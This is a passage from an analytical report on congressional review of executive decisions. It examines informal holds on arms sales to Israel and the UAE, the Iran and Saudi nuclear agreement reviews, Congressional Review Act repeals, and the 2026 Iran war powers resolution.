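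| Israel: attack helicopters, vehicles and other equipment, $6.67 billion | Meeks | Since early fall 2025 | Formal notice on January 30, 2026 |
| Israel: 40,000 heavy bombs, $2.8 billion | Jeanne Shaheen and Meeks | Since July 2026, at least in the Senate | Still on hold on September 18, 2026 |

The first case is the best documented. Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had lifted her own hold, and both Republican chairs supported the sale. The department answered Meeks's questions and offered him briefings, but he still wouldn't clear the sale. It had been in review for more than the 20 days that Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025) describes as typical for senior lawmakers.

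Meeks accused the administration of bypassing Congress. Bowman, in *Administration acts to arm Israel*, replied that it had done the opposite, since the formal notice started the review the law requires. Bowman is a former Senate adviser now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. He would keep the tiered review but objects to letting one member stop a sale indefinitely before most of Congress can consider it.

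Bowman is right about the law, and his objection is serious. A hold gives a veto to four people, each elected by a single state or district, who can use it without explaining themselves in public. But his alternative is weaker than it looks, because Congress can't be sure of finishing a resolution within the 15-day window for sales to Israel. A lawmaker who gives up a hold in return for that window gives up most of Congress's leverage.

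Meeks objected that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, and he repeated this objection in 2026. The Stimson Center wrote that by overriding his hold on the UAE sale, the administration signaled it was willing to accept the country's role in Sudan's civil war. A month later the Senate voted on the sale and let it proceed.

By January 2026 the administration was making less effort to consult Congress. Meeks said the administration told him one hour beforehand that it would formally notify Congress, gave no reason, and refused his committee briefings with the President's envoy, Steve Witkoff (Jewish Insider, *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel*, 2026). If his account is right, even the old promise to explain exceptions had lapsed. The sale was not obviously urgent, since the weapons were probably years from delivery.

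A news report that Reader Supported News reposted as *Trump Officials Bypass Congress to Push Billions in Weapons Aid to Israel* described this as the third time the administration had bypassed informal review for Israel, while Meeks called it the second. The higher count presumably includes the emergency waiver of February 28, 2025.

But the same administration did not always move quickly. The January package had spent three or four months in informal review before the department lost patience. *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (Everett and Mueller, 2026) reported on September 18 that Shaheen had been blocking the bomb sale since July, so it had waited at least seven weeks. Meeks added his own hold on September 16, saying he lacked assurances about how Israel would use 2,000-pound bombs in crowded parts of Gaza and Lebanon. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan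 to sell heavy bombs* (Lee, 2026), an Associated Press story, says lawmakers got informal notice only on September 15, though the Senate committee may have received it earlier.

Lee thought Meeks's objection was unlikely to affect the sale, because Rubio could declare another emergency. Rubio could also proceed without one by sending the formal notice and waiting 15 days. By September 18 he had done neither, so the holds may have been delaying the sale, though the department may also have had its own reasons to wait.

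### What gives a hold its force

A hold works because, if the department ignores it and sends formal notice, any senator can introduce a resolution and force a vote while the buyer watches. It can avoid that by settling the objection privately. Without the formal window, the department would have little reason to act on a hold.

The administration's choices in 2019 and 2025 fit this explanation. In 2019 it could have overridden Menendez's holds by sending the formal notices and waiting 30 days. But a majority of the Senate opposed the sales, and opponents would have had a month to act before anyone signed a contract. By declaring an emergency, the administration avoided both the holds and the window. In February 2025 it let the window open for the Israeli sale, when it had little reason to fear a vote. Only 15 senators were opposed when the Senate voted on arms for Israel that April. Fear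 of a vote can't fully explain these choices, however, because Rubio waived the review of another Israeli sale three weeks after the first notice.

The other reason to respect a hold is to keep the goodwill of the two committees. The State Department needs both for legislation, and the Senate committee also handles its nominees. Diana Ohlbaum and Rachel Stohl, two arms control experts quoted by Stark, predicted that members would regard a White House decision to ignore holds as "an assault on congressional prerogatives". Senator Lindsey Graham, an ally of Trump, called for abolishing the emergency exception after Pompeo used it.

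The reaction in 2025 was much milder. Meeks protested, and by his account his Republican colleagues kept quiet. Five months after the first override, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted along party lines for the bill that would raise the reporting thresholds. The Stimson Center points out that higher thresholds would also remove many sales from the informal review. The department loses little goodwill by ignoring the committee's senior Democrat if the committee's majority doesn't mind.

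An administration that is willing to fight in public and lose the committees' goodwill can treat the informal review as a courtesy, so none of the four committee leaders can any longer count on stopping a sale alone. Lawmakers still learn about a sale early, which gives them time to prepare a resolution or alert the press, and they may get answers, as Meeks did in February 2025. They also keep the statutory window, unless the President waives it, and can pass an ordinary law to block the sale before delivery.

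### Sales that officials never propose

Officials who expect objections may drop some sales before they reach the four lawmakers. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, a phrase Carl Friedrich coined in the 1930s. Decision-makers adjust their plans to suit whoever could punish them, so the punishment rarely has to happen. If officials drop or shrink every sale that Congress would reject, Congress may have a great deal of influence without ever blocking one.

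In 1984, then-Senator Joe Biden wrote that Congress had never vetoed an arms sale, but that the administration "knew that Congress could veto a sale" and therefore gave early notice and took its opinions into account. The Supreme Court had largely removed that threat the year before. Because only 34 senators are needed to save a sale, officials should have less reason to adjust their plans. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025), a study by a Georgetown law student, finds that oversight of arms sales has been eroding since the 1980s, as this argument would predict.

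The argument's weakness is that it can explain almost any record. A blocked sale counts as evidence of congressional influence, but so does the absence of blocked sales, because officials must have been careful about what they proposed. Someone who believes that Congress has no influence over arms sales can cite the same absence. The Congressional Research Service states as fact that opposition during consultations has affected the timing and composition of some sales, but says only that Congress "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others.

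### What could test the argument

Arms packages that changed between the first consultation and the formal notice are the most direct evidence of Congress's informal influence. In the fall of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the George H.W. Bush administration planned to sell Saudi Arabia more than $20 billion worth of weapons, according to press reports. Members of Congress objected to reviewing such a large package just before they adjourned. The administration formally proposed about $7 billion, limited to what the Saudis needed most urgently, and agreed to leave other major decisions until at least January 1991. Officials might have put the urgent items first anyway, but the Congressional Research Service records both the objection and an agreement that addressed it before any vote.

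In 2007 George W. Bush's administration delayed a sale of munitions to Saudi Arabia for months because of opposition in Congress. According to the Arms Control Association, members did not contest other sales to Saudi Arabia and its neighbors during that time, although these were worth billions of dollars. This makes the delay easier to attribute to Congress, since a general problem with Saudi Arabia or with the State Department's paperwork would probably have slowed the other sales too.

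A resolution to block the sale of eight F-16s to Pakistan failed in 2016, but the sale still fell through. Members of Congress objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and Pakistan let the offer expire in late May. A list of votes would record this as a defeat for the sale's opponents, even though the planes were never delivered. Congress stopped the sale through its control over the aid money, which would not have worked against a country paying for its own weapons.

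State Department officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that they believed congressional review was hindering arms exports. Their statements are useful evidence because they had no reason to flatter Congress, though they were complaining and may have exaggerated. The 2020 proposal to abolish the review would also have been pointless if the review made no difference. Miller, a former official, was describing anticipated reactions in the remark about adjusting sales early.

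The inspector general's findings also allow a near-experimental comparison. While lawmakers were holding large transfers of precision-guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the department kept approving smaller transfers that fell below the reporting thresholds, including parts for the same kind of bomb. The buyers, the war and the officials were the same, so the main difference was whether the department had to notify Congress. In 2018 and again in 2019, an under secretary told the secretary of state that the department would approve more of these small transfers despite the holds. The department defended this by calling holds "informal, non-binding" and denied that it had ever aligned its approvals with them.

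The administration clearly wanted to send these weapons, and the holds kept the larger shipments back until Pompeo declared the emergency. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the roll calls, but it shows only how holds affected sales that officials had already proposed, not how many sales they never proposed. Their readiness to use small transfers suggests they were not especially worried about what Congress thought.

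Political scientists suggest in Good Authority that Congress is best at blocking sales when the executive agrees with it, which is another reason for caution. For example, the Biden administration had paused deliveries of 2,000-pound bombs to Israel, so a hold on those would have met little resistance. A test of informal holds would have to separate sales the executive wanted from sales it already had doubts about.

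The executive branch should have the records for such a test. Since 1976 the Pentagon, and later the State Department, have sent the committees a confidential notice before most large government-to-government sales. A researcher could compare each of these with the formal notice that followed, if one did. If congressional opposition affects sales, packages should shrink or disappear more often when that opposition is strong, and should have done so less often after Congress lost its veto in 1983. Outsiders cannot see the confidential notices, but the two committees received them and could ask their own staff to make the comparison.

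## Review of nuclear agreements: Iran in 2015 and Saudi Arabia in 2026

Congress gives itself more time to review nuclear agreements than arms sales, and it receives much more documentation. It had 60 days for the Iran agreement in 2015 and has nearly four months for the Saudi one in 2026. The extra time has done little to help opponents block either agreement, mainly because of how Congress divided that time. The documentation has been more useful because outsiders could check the President's claims against the text.

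### The Iran review act

On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama's administration and five other governments had negotiated the agreement, and Obama did not intend to submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote. Congress had prepared for this in May by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House.

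The act gave Obama five days to send Congress the agreement, with its annexes and any side agreements, and a report from the Secretary of State on whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Congress then had 30 calendar days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived between July 10 and September 7, a period that included the August recess. The negotiators finished five days too late for the 30-day review, so Congress had 60 days.

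Obama could not lift statutory sanctions during the review. If both chambers passed a joint resolution of disapproval, this bar would continue for 12 days while he considered it, and for another 10 days after a veto. The arms sale law has no such extension.

The 60-day bar on sanctions relief delayed nothing, although relief was most of what Iran stood to gain. The bar ended in September 2015, and the agreement granted relief only after Iran had dismantled much of its enrichment equipment, which took until January 2016.

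### Two votes short

The act contained a fast track for restoring sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but none for a resolution of disapproval. Senators could therefore filibuster the resolution. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate, two short of the 60 votes needed.

| Date in 2015 | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Senate: end debate on disapproval | 58–42 | Two votes short |
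| September 10 | House: declare that Obama had not sent all the documents | 245–186 | Passed |
| September 11 | House: approve the agreement | 162–269 | Failed |
| September 11 | House: bar sanctions relief until January 2017 | 247–186 | Passed, but died in the Senate |
| September 15 | Senate: end debate, second attempt | 56–42 | Four votes short |
| September 17 | Senate: end debate, third attempt | 56–42 | Four votes short |

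The filibuster meant Obama did not have to use his veto, but the agreement would probably have survived without it. Under the arms sale rules, 58 senators would have been enough to pass the resolution. Obama would have vetoed it, and the 42 senators on his side were eight more than he needed to sustain the veto.

The House never voted on disapproval itself. Instead, members argued over two documents that Congress had ordered the President to hand over, which covered inspections of Iran's past nuclear work. Some Republicans argued that the review period had not begun because Congress had not received them. The documents were agreements between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which keeps such arrangements confidential. The administration said it did not have copies.

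### What section 123 requires

The Saudi agreement falls under an older and more general law, section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States needs a "123 agreement" with a country before American companies can sell it reactors, critical reactor parts or fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the procedure.

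An agreement must meet nine conditions. For instance, the other country must accept IAEA safeguards, and it must get American consent before enriching uranium supplied under the agreement. The State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with a classified annex, explaining how the agreement meets these conditions. The President must also determine in writing that the agreement does not pose an "unreasonable risk" to American security.

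Congress reviews a nuclear cooperation agreement, or 123 agreement, in two periods: 30 days for consultation with the two foreign affairs committees, then 60 days for Congress as a whole. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can enter into force when the second period ends unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval. If the President exempts an agreement from any condition, it can enter into force only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval. Every 123 agreement now in force counts as non-exempt.

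The dispute over Saudi Arabia concerns two protections that are not among the nine conditions. One is a promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can yield material for a bomb. Nonproliferation experts call this promise the "gold standard". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), only two of the 26 agreements in force meet it, those with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Taiwan. The other protection is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look for nuclear work a country has not declared. It is in force in more than 140 countries, but not in Saudi Arabia.

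In a 2019 defense law, Congress tried to make the Additional Protocol harder to avoid. For a new partner without the protocol, the President must send Congress a report justifying the agreement, then wait at least 90 days before submitting a proliferation assessment. The Trump administration sent this report for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Congress knew nine months before the formal review that the agreement would not require the protocol, but the law did not give it a vote at that stage.

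### The Saudi agreement, by date

The dates below come mainly from *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) and from the senators who oppose the agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Trump signs the determination that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk |
| July 20 and 22 | The American and Saudi energy ministers sign the agreement |
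| July 23 | Trump posts that it is "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords |
| August 24 | The administration sends the agreement to Congress |
| Mid-September | House Democrats propose a measure to block it |
| October 15 | Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduce a joint resolution of disapproval |
| November 3 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers for the Congress that starts in January |
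| November 29 | The Senate committee's time to act on the resolution runs out |
| December 13 | The date by which senators expected a vote |

(One analysis, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), dates the submission to July 24, which must be a misprint.)

In the Abraham Accords, the UAE, Bahrain and others recognized Israel. Trump's condition is not in the text he submitted a month later.

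On December 1, Merkley and Markey said they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, described the resolution as unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. The two senators said they wanted members to go on record. AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later in December.

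### How 90 days became 111

The law counts "days of continuous session", which include weekends and exclude only days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* incorrectly calls these working days.

From August 24 to December 13 is 111 calendar days, so the count must have skipped about 21. The dates suggest when.

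| Stage | Approximate dates | Calendar days | Days counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the summer recess | August 24 to mid-September | 21 | 0 |
| Consultation with committees | Mid-September to mid-October | 30 | 30 |
| Review by the whole Congress | Mid-October to December 13 | 60 | 60 |

This is a reconstruction from the expected end date, but it fits the senators' decision to introduce their resolution on October 15. The session clock stopped during the summer recess, so the review did not lose that time. Under the 30-day arms sale clock, three of the four weeks would have fallen in the recess. The session clock apparently did not stop for the election campaign, when members were mostly at home. Congress can keep it running by holding pro forma sessions, very short meetings with no business, every few days instead of formally adjourning. Congressional leaders can therefore speed up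 or slow down the review by how they schedule a recess.

If Congress ends its final session before the 90 days are up, the count restarts from zero in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, three weeks after December 13. If the administration had waited until mid-October to submit the agreement, the review would have started over in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

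President George W. Bush submitted a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia in May 2008. Beth (2008), in *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia*, calculated that Congress would reach only day 77 of the review period before its planned adjournment in September. Russia went to war with Georgia in August, and Bush withdrew the agreement on September 8, around day 59. It took effect in January 2011. This is a good argument for a longer window, since a 30-day calendar window would have closed in June, two months before the war, although Bush, not Congress, decided to stop the agreement.

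Opponents get much less floor time than the 90-day review suggests. Committees have 45 days to report a resolution before the law automatically discharges them, so the Senate committee could hold its resolution until Sunday, November 29. The President's usual ten days also count against the 90, because section 123 does not extend the review while he decides. To be sure of the President's decision before December 13, both chambers had to pass the resolution by Tuesday, December 1. If the committee used all its time, that left two working days for floor action and no time to override a veto. In a 30-day arms sale review, senators can move to discharge the committee after ten days, which leaves opponents about a week.

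Also on December 1, Merkley and Markey told reporters that a vote was still several days away. The delay probably made little difference, since they didn't have the votes. But a more popular resolution would have faced the same delay, and another obstacle in the House, where the law encourages the Rules Committee to arrange a quick vote but doesn't require it.

### What the file contained

The administration sent Congress the agreement, a separate safeguards agreement, the unclassified proliferation assessment, a memorandum by two cabinet secretaries and a letter from the country's top nuclear regulator. It also sent the classified part of the assessment and two confidential side letters. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, examined most of the public documents within about a week.

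*Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), by the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, compared Trump's claims about the agreement with its text and found that the text fell short. According to AIPAC, Trump had said there would be "no enrichment" in Saudi Arabia. The text allows enrichment if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5 percent, enough for ordinary reactor fuel, and could rise to 20 percent after a second study. Enriching uranium to 20 percent is most of the work of making it weapons-grade.

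Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the agreement upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The safeguards document lets inspectors visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, which goes beyond Saudi Arabia's existing obligations, but it covers only sites where the two countries work together. A Saudi uranium mine, or a workshop that develops centrifuges without using uranium, could fall outside it.

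The proliferation assessment acknowledges "concerning public statements" by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow suit if Iran built a nuclear bomb, and notes that the country lacks comprehensive export controls. It still concludes that the agreement has strong terms. The State Department writes these assessments, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had recommended the agreement, so Congress was relying on one of the agreement's advocates for an official evaluation.

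The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium after ten years, on its own or with another country's help. The Arms Control Association thinks this term may be in one of the secret side letters. If so, the public text leaves out one of the most important parts of the deal.

On November 30, the Arms Control Association complained that Congress had held no public hearings and that key documents were still classified. The lack of hearings is mostly Congress's responsibility, since the Atomic Energy Act requires the two committees to hold hearings and report a recommendation during the 60 days. In 2015, the secretaries of state, energy and the treasury defended the Iran agreement in public before committees of both chambers. Even the Russian agreement got a House hearing within a month.

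Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. A public hearing would have forced him either to defend an agreement that fell short of that standard or to attack a Republican president.

When Reuters asked about the danger of an arms race, a White House official cited Trump's statement that the agreement was for civilian purposes only, and said it would help American industry, workers and supply chains. Supporters also argue that Russia or China would otherwise build the reactors with fewer safeguards. This is a serious argument for some kind of agreement, since Saudi Arabia has already sought bids from both countries. It is less convincing on enrichment, because neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology, and both belong to an export group whose guidelines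 discourage such transfers.

### What the reviews changed

Measured by the five effects, the two reviews look like this.

| Effect | Iran, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No | Very unlikely |
| Changing terms | Written assurances from Obama; no change to the text | No change to the text |
| Delay | None beyond the agreement's own schedule | About 16 weeks |
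| Information | Public hearings and most documents | Most documents, but no public hearings |
| Members on record | All 100 senators and nearly all representatives | A Senate vote expected |

Obama gave his assurances in a letter of August 19, 2015, to Representative Jerrold Nadler, an undecided New York Democrat. He promised to keep enforcing sanctions over terrorism and human rights and to strengthen military cooperation with Israel. Nadler then backed the agreement. Reagan had sent senators a similar letter about the AWACS planes, but his set conditions on the sale itself. Obama could promise only what his own government would do, because changing the agreement's text would have meant reopening talks with six other governments.

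Congress may have had more influence in the Saudi case before there was an agreement to review. Talks stalled repeatedly for more than a decade because the Saudis would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. Members of both parties wanted these conditions, and negotiators knew that any agreement would have to go through Congress. But the earlier administrations wanted them too, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of a review added. That prospect did not stop the second Trump administration from dropping both conditions.

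Rubio's position shows how little Congress could rely on its former members. As a senator, he wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both. Markey's current bill, the No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026 (S. 4243), would instead change the default, so that a Saudi agreement could not take effect without a vote of approval in Congress. congress.wiki's *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* (2026) objects that this would give Congress an effective veto, politicize security decisions and complicate diplomacy. Members introduced similar bills in earlier Congresses, and none became law. Trump would presumably veto this one, but its rule would have required him to win majorities in both chambers, rather than just the 34 senators he now needs to sustain a veto.

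### After the agreement takes effect

Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop or restrict the agreement once Democrats take over in January. They would lose the fast track and have to use ordinary legislation, which can be filibustered and vetoed.

The best precedent is the nuclear agreement with China that Reagan submitted in July 1985. Congress let it take effect but passed a law that forbade export licenses until the President had certified that China would use the exports peacefully and had reported on China's nonproliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989, Congress suspended cooperation and added another condition. American companies could not use the agreement until March 1998, almost 13 years after its submission, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). That delay is far longer than any review period has produced. But Reagan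 and George H.W. Bush signed those laws, and Trump has no obvious reason to sign a similar law restricting his own agreement.

Spending bills offer Congress a better chance, because a President who vetoes one may shut down part of the government. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress limited the Export-Import Bank's support for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the country met nonproliferation conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). Trump signed the first of these limits. The planned reactors would cost tens of billions of dollars, so losing American export finance could hurt, though the Saudis might be able to pay without it.

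Committee chairs can act without the President. From January, Democrats will be able to hold the hearings that Republicans did not, call officials to testify and press for the release of the side letters.

The agreement permits nuclear trade but doesn't guarantee any, and each export still needs a license or other authorization. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that an export fails the legal criteria, the President can overrule it, but must first give Congress 60 session days to object. The law still calls for Congress to object by concurrent resolution, which would probably have no legal force after *Chadha*.

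Enrichment is the decision most likely to be left to Trump's successor. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the two-year joint study begins at once, the study will end in December 2028, a month before Trump's term does. A delay could leave the written consent to the next President, who could refuse it. The Iran agreement also depended on the next President. It survived its review in 2015 without either chamber voting to approve it, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress to withdraw from it in May 2018.

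## Disapproval under other rules: US regulations, the Iran war and Europe

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has overturned 42 federal agency rules with the same kind of resolution. In June 2026 both chambers directed President Trump to end the Iran war, using a concurrent resolution that he could not veto, but the war continued. In Britain and the European Union, legislators can block some executive decisions without anyone's signature, but they hardly ever do. These cases help separate the effect of the President's veto from the effect of Congress's reluctance.

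### Agency rules and a change of President

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to report new rules to Congress. Members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Major rules, such as those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, normally can't take effect for 60 days. Other rules can take effect sooner, so Congress often votes on rules that are already in force.

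In the Senate, 30 members can discharge a committee that hasn't acted within 20 days. (For an arms sale, one senator can force a vote on discharge.) The Senate then debates the resolution for at most ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster it. The House has no fast-track procedure and depends on its leaders to schedule a vote.

If the President signs the resolution, the rule loses effect and the agency may not issue a "substantially similar" one, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Only a new law can lift that ban. This is harsher than blocking an arms sale, which the State Department could propose again a month later.

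| Years | President who signed | Rules overturned | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017–18 | Trump | 16 | Obama, except for one rule issued in July 2017 |
| 2021 | Biden | 3 | Trump |
| 2025, to December 11 | Trump | 22 | Biden |

Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) reports that Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions that overturned rules. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, and members of Congress introduced more than 500 resolutions against them, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress has therefore overturned about one rule in 2,600.

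In all but one case, a new President approved the repeal of something his predecessor's administration had done. The exception was a July 2017 rule on arbitration in consumer finance contracts, issued during Trump's first term by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which an Obama appointee still headed. When Congress voted to repeal the work of a President's own appointees, he vetoed the resolution. This has happened 17 times, including 11 times under Biden in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, and Congress has never overridden one of these vetoes. Trump's only veto under the act, in 2020, protected a student loan rule from his own Education Department.

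An ordinary 60-day review would usually end before a new President took office, so the act includes a "lookback" provision. If Congress ends its yearly session before it has had 60 working days to consider a rule, a new review period begins in the next session. In an election year, this usually lets a new President and Congress repeal rules the old administration issued after about August.

A new President does not always lead to repeals, however. Democrats controlled Congress when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, but they repealed nothing under the act. Even in 2025 Congress was selective. Republicans had introduced nearly 75 resolutions by late May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tracking the repeal of Biden regulations through the Congressional Review Act* (2025), but only 22 had become law by mid-December. Some of the resolutions were probably House and Senate versions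 of the same measure, and each vote takes Senate time away from other business.

The act also offers unusually good evidence that officials plan around a review, which is hard to prove for arms sales. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* credits the White House's regulatory office under Biden with timing rules to limit later repeals. It also finds that advocacy groups' lawsuits to compel agencies to issue rules late in the term had unfortunate consequences, and that most of the actions Congress overturned in 2025 were environmental. But an agency that finishes a rule in July to avoid a hostile Congress in January escapes the review, and may still issue exactly the rule it wanted.

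### The Iran war resolution of June 2026

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto, requires military action to end within 60 days unless Congress approves it. Section 5(c) also lets Congress order the President to remove forces sooner by passing a concurrent resolution.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, so the 60-day limit ran out on May 1. Trump said the limit did not apply because an April 7 ceasefire had ended the hostilities. Zengerle (2026) reported in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* that attacks had continued and American forces were still blockading Iranian ports.

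Opponents of the war then turned to section 5(c), partly because of a mismatch in the fast-track rules. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that concurrent resolutions have had a fast track in both chambers since 1973. After *Chadha*, Congress created one for joint resolutions, but only in the Senate. House members can therefore force a vote only on a concurrent resolution, which probably doesn't bind the President. Senators can force a vote on a joint resolution, which would, but House leaders can then refuse to bring it to a vote.

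The House had passed three earlier concurrent resolutions of this kind, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and all three died in the Senate. Two of them apparently died because they used a verb other than "remove", the verb in section 5(c). The sponsors of the 2026 measure, H.Con.Res. 86, copied the statute's wording closely. The House passed it on June 3 by 215 votes to 208, two weeks after Republican leaders postponed a vote they seemed likely to lose.

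The Senate agreed on June 23, by 50 votes to 48. Four Republicans voted in favor and one Democrat against. It was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to pass both chambers. (Congress had passed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both.)

A White House official said the vote had "no significance" and blamed "Republican absences", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The official added that the ceasefire had ended hostilities, so there were none to remove anyone from. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless".

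The official was right about the absences. Two Republicans missed the vote, and if both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie. But the Senate acts by a majority of those who vote, so the absences don't affect whether the measure counts. The claim about hostilities was soon outdated. American forces were striking Iran again within days, according to Al Jazeera's *US strikes Iran for second day*, and Trump told Congress in a letter dated July 10 that hostilities had resumed three days earlier.

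### Did the resolution bind the President?

The White House's main legal argument, based on *Chadha*, is that the resolution never went to the President for signature or veto. Anderson, a former government lawyer now at the Brookings Institution, writes that most experts think section 5(c) is unconstitutional for this reason.

Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the resolution, insisted that it was "binding under the War Powers Resolution", according to Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026). The advocacy group Demand Progress, which campaigned for enforcing the resolution, makes the fullest case that it was binding in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. In *Chadha*, the House tried to take back part of a power that Congress had delegated to the executive. But the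 Constitution gives Congress the power to start a war, and Congress had not delegated that power. On this view, the resolution enforced an existing limit on the President, so it did not need to follow the procedure for making a new law. The group also stresses that no court has ruled on section 5(c).

The memo's description of *Chadha* as a case about a one-house veto does little to support its argument, since the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a two-house veto two weeks later. The memo's point about delegation is stronger, but it assumes that the President had no authority of his own to attack Iran, which the executive disputes. It also wouldn't justify concurrent resolutions against arms sales, because Congress did delegate the power to sell arms.

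Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, which considers the war illegal, concedes that the U.S. Supreme Court is unlikely to exempt war powers from *Chadha* soon, but argues that the resolution still matters. In a 1952 case over President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. After June 23 it was hard to argue that Congress had consented to the war by staying silent.

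Anderson adds that a resolution like this weakens one argument executive branch lawyers use to defend unauthorized military action, which is that past Congresses went along with it. Anderson also notes that a resolution could matter in court, because judges usually avoid disputes over war powers but some have suggested that they might hear one if Congress had formally objected.

Both consequences depend on someone getting the question into court, and it isn't clear who has the right to sue. Meeks proposed that the House direct its Speaker to sue, which a Republican House was unlikely to approve. A new Democratic House could give the proposal a better chance from January. On September 24 the advocacy group NIAC Action sued to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*).

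### What followed in Congress and in Iran

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 23 | The Senate passes H.Con.Res. 86, 50–48 |
| June 24 | The Senate rejects a nearly identical resolution, 47–50 |
| July 7 | Hostilities resume, by Trump's account; the administration claims a new 60-day period |
| July 13 | Trump says the United States is reinstating its blockade |
| July 23 | The House passes a second concurrent resolution, 214–208 |
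| September 15 | The House passes a third, 220–204 |
| September 24 | The Senate rejects the second, 49–50 |
| November 19 | The Senate rejects the third, 48–51 |

The administration did not change its strategy in response to the June resolution, according to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026). The new 60-day period also ran out, in early September, and the fighting continued. In November, Senator Tim Kaine complained on the Senate floor that Trump had never complied with the resolution, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

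The Senate majority lasted about a day. On June 24 Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch and called Bill Cassidy of Louisiana a "lunatic". Cassidy told reporters, "I am voting for war powers until I get a briefing." Within hours the Vice President and the President's envoy briefed him at the White House, and he returned to the Capitol and voted no (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*).

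Thom Tillis of North Carolina had a similar complaint. He had given the administration 60 days from July 10 to convince him that the war was on the right track, and said he first heard from officials a week before the September vote. He said he voted for the resolution to tell them "it is time to engage Congress". He voted against the next resolution in November.

So the votes drew out some information, which is one of the five effects a window can have. A senator whose vote could decide the result got a private briefing from the Vice President on the day he demanded it. But only he heard the explanation, and the opponents lost their majority as a result.

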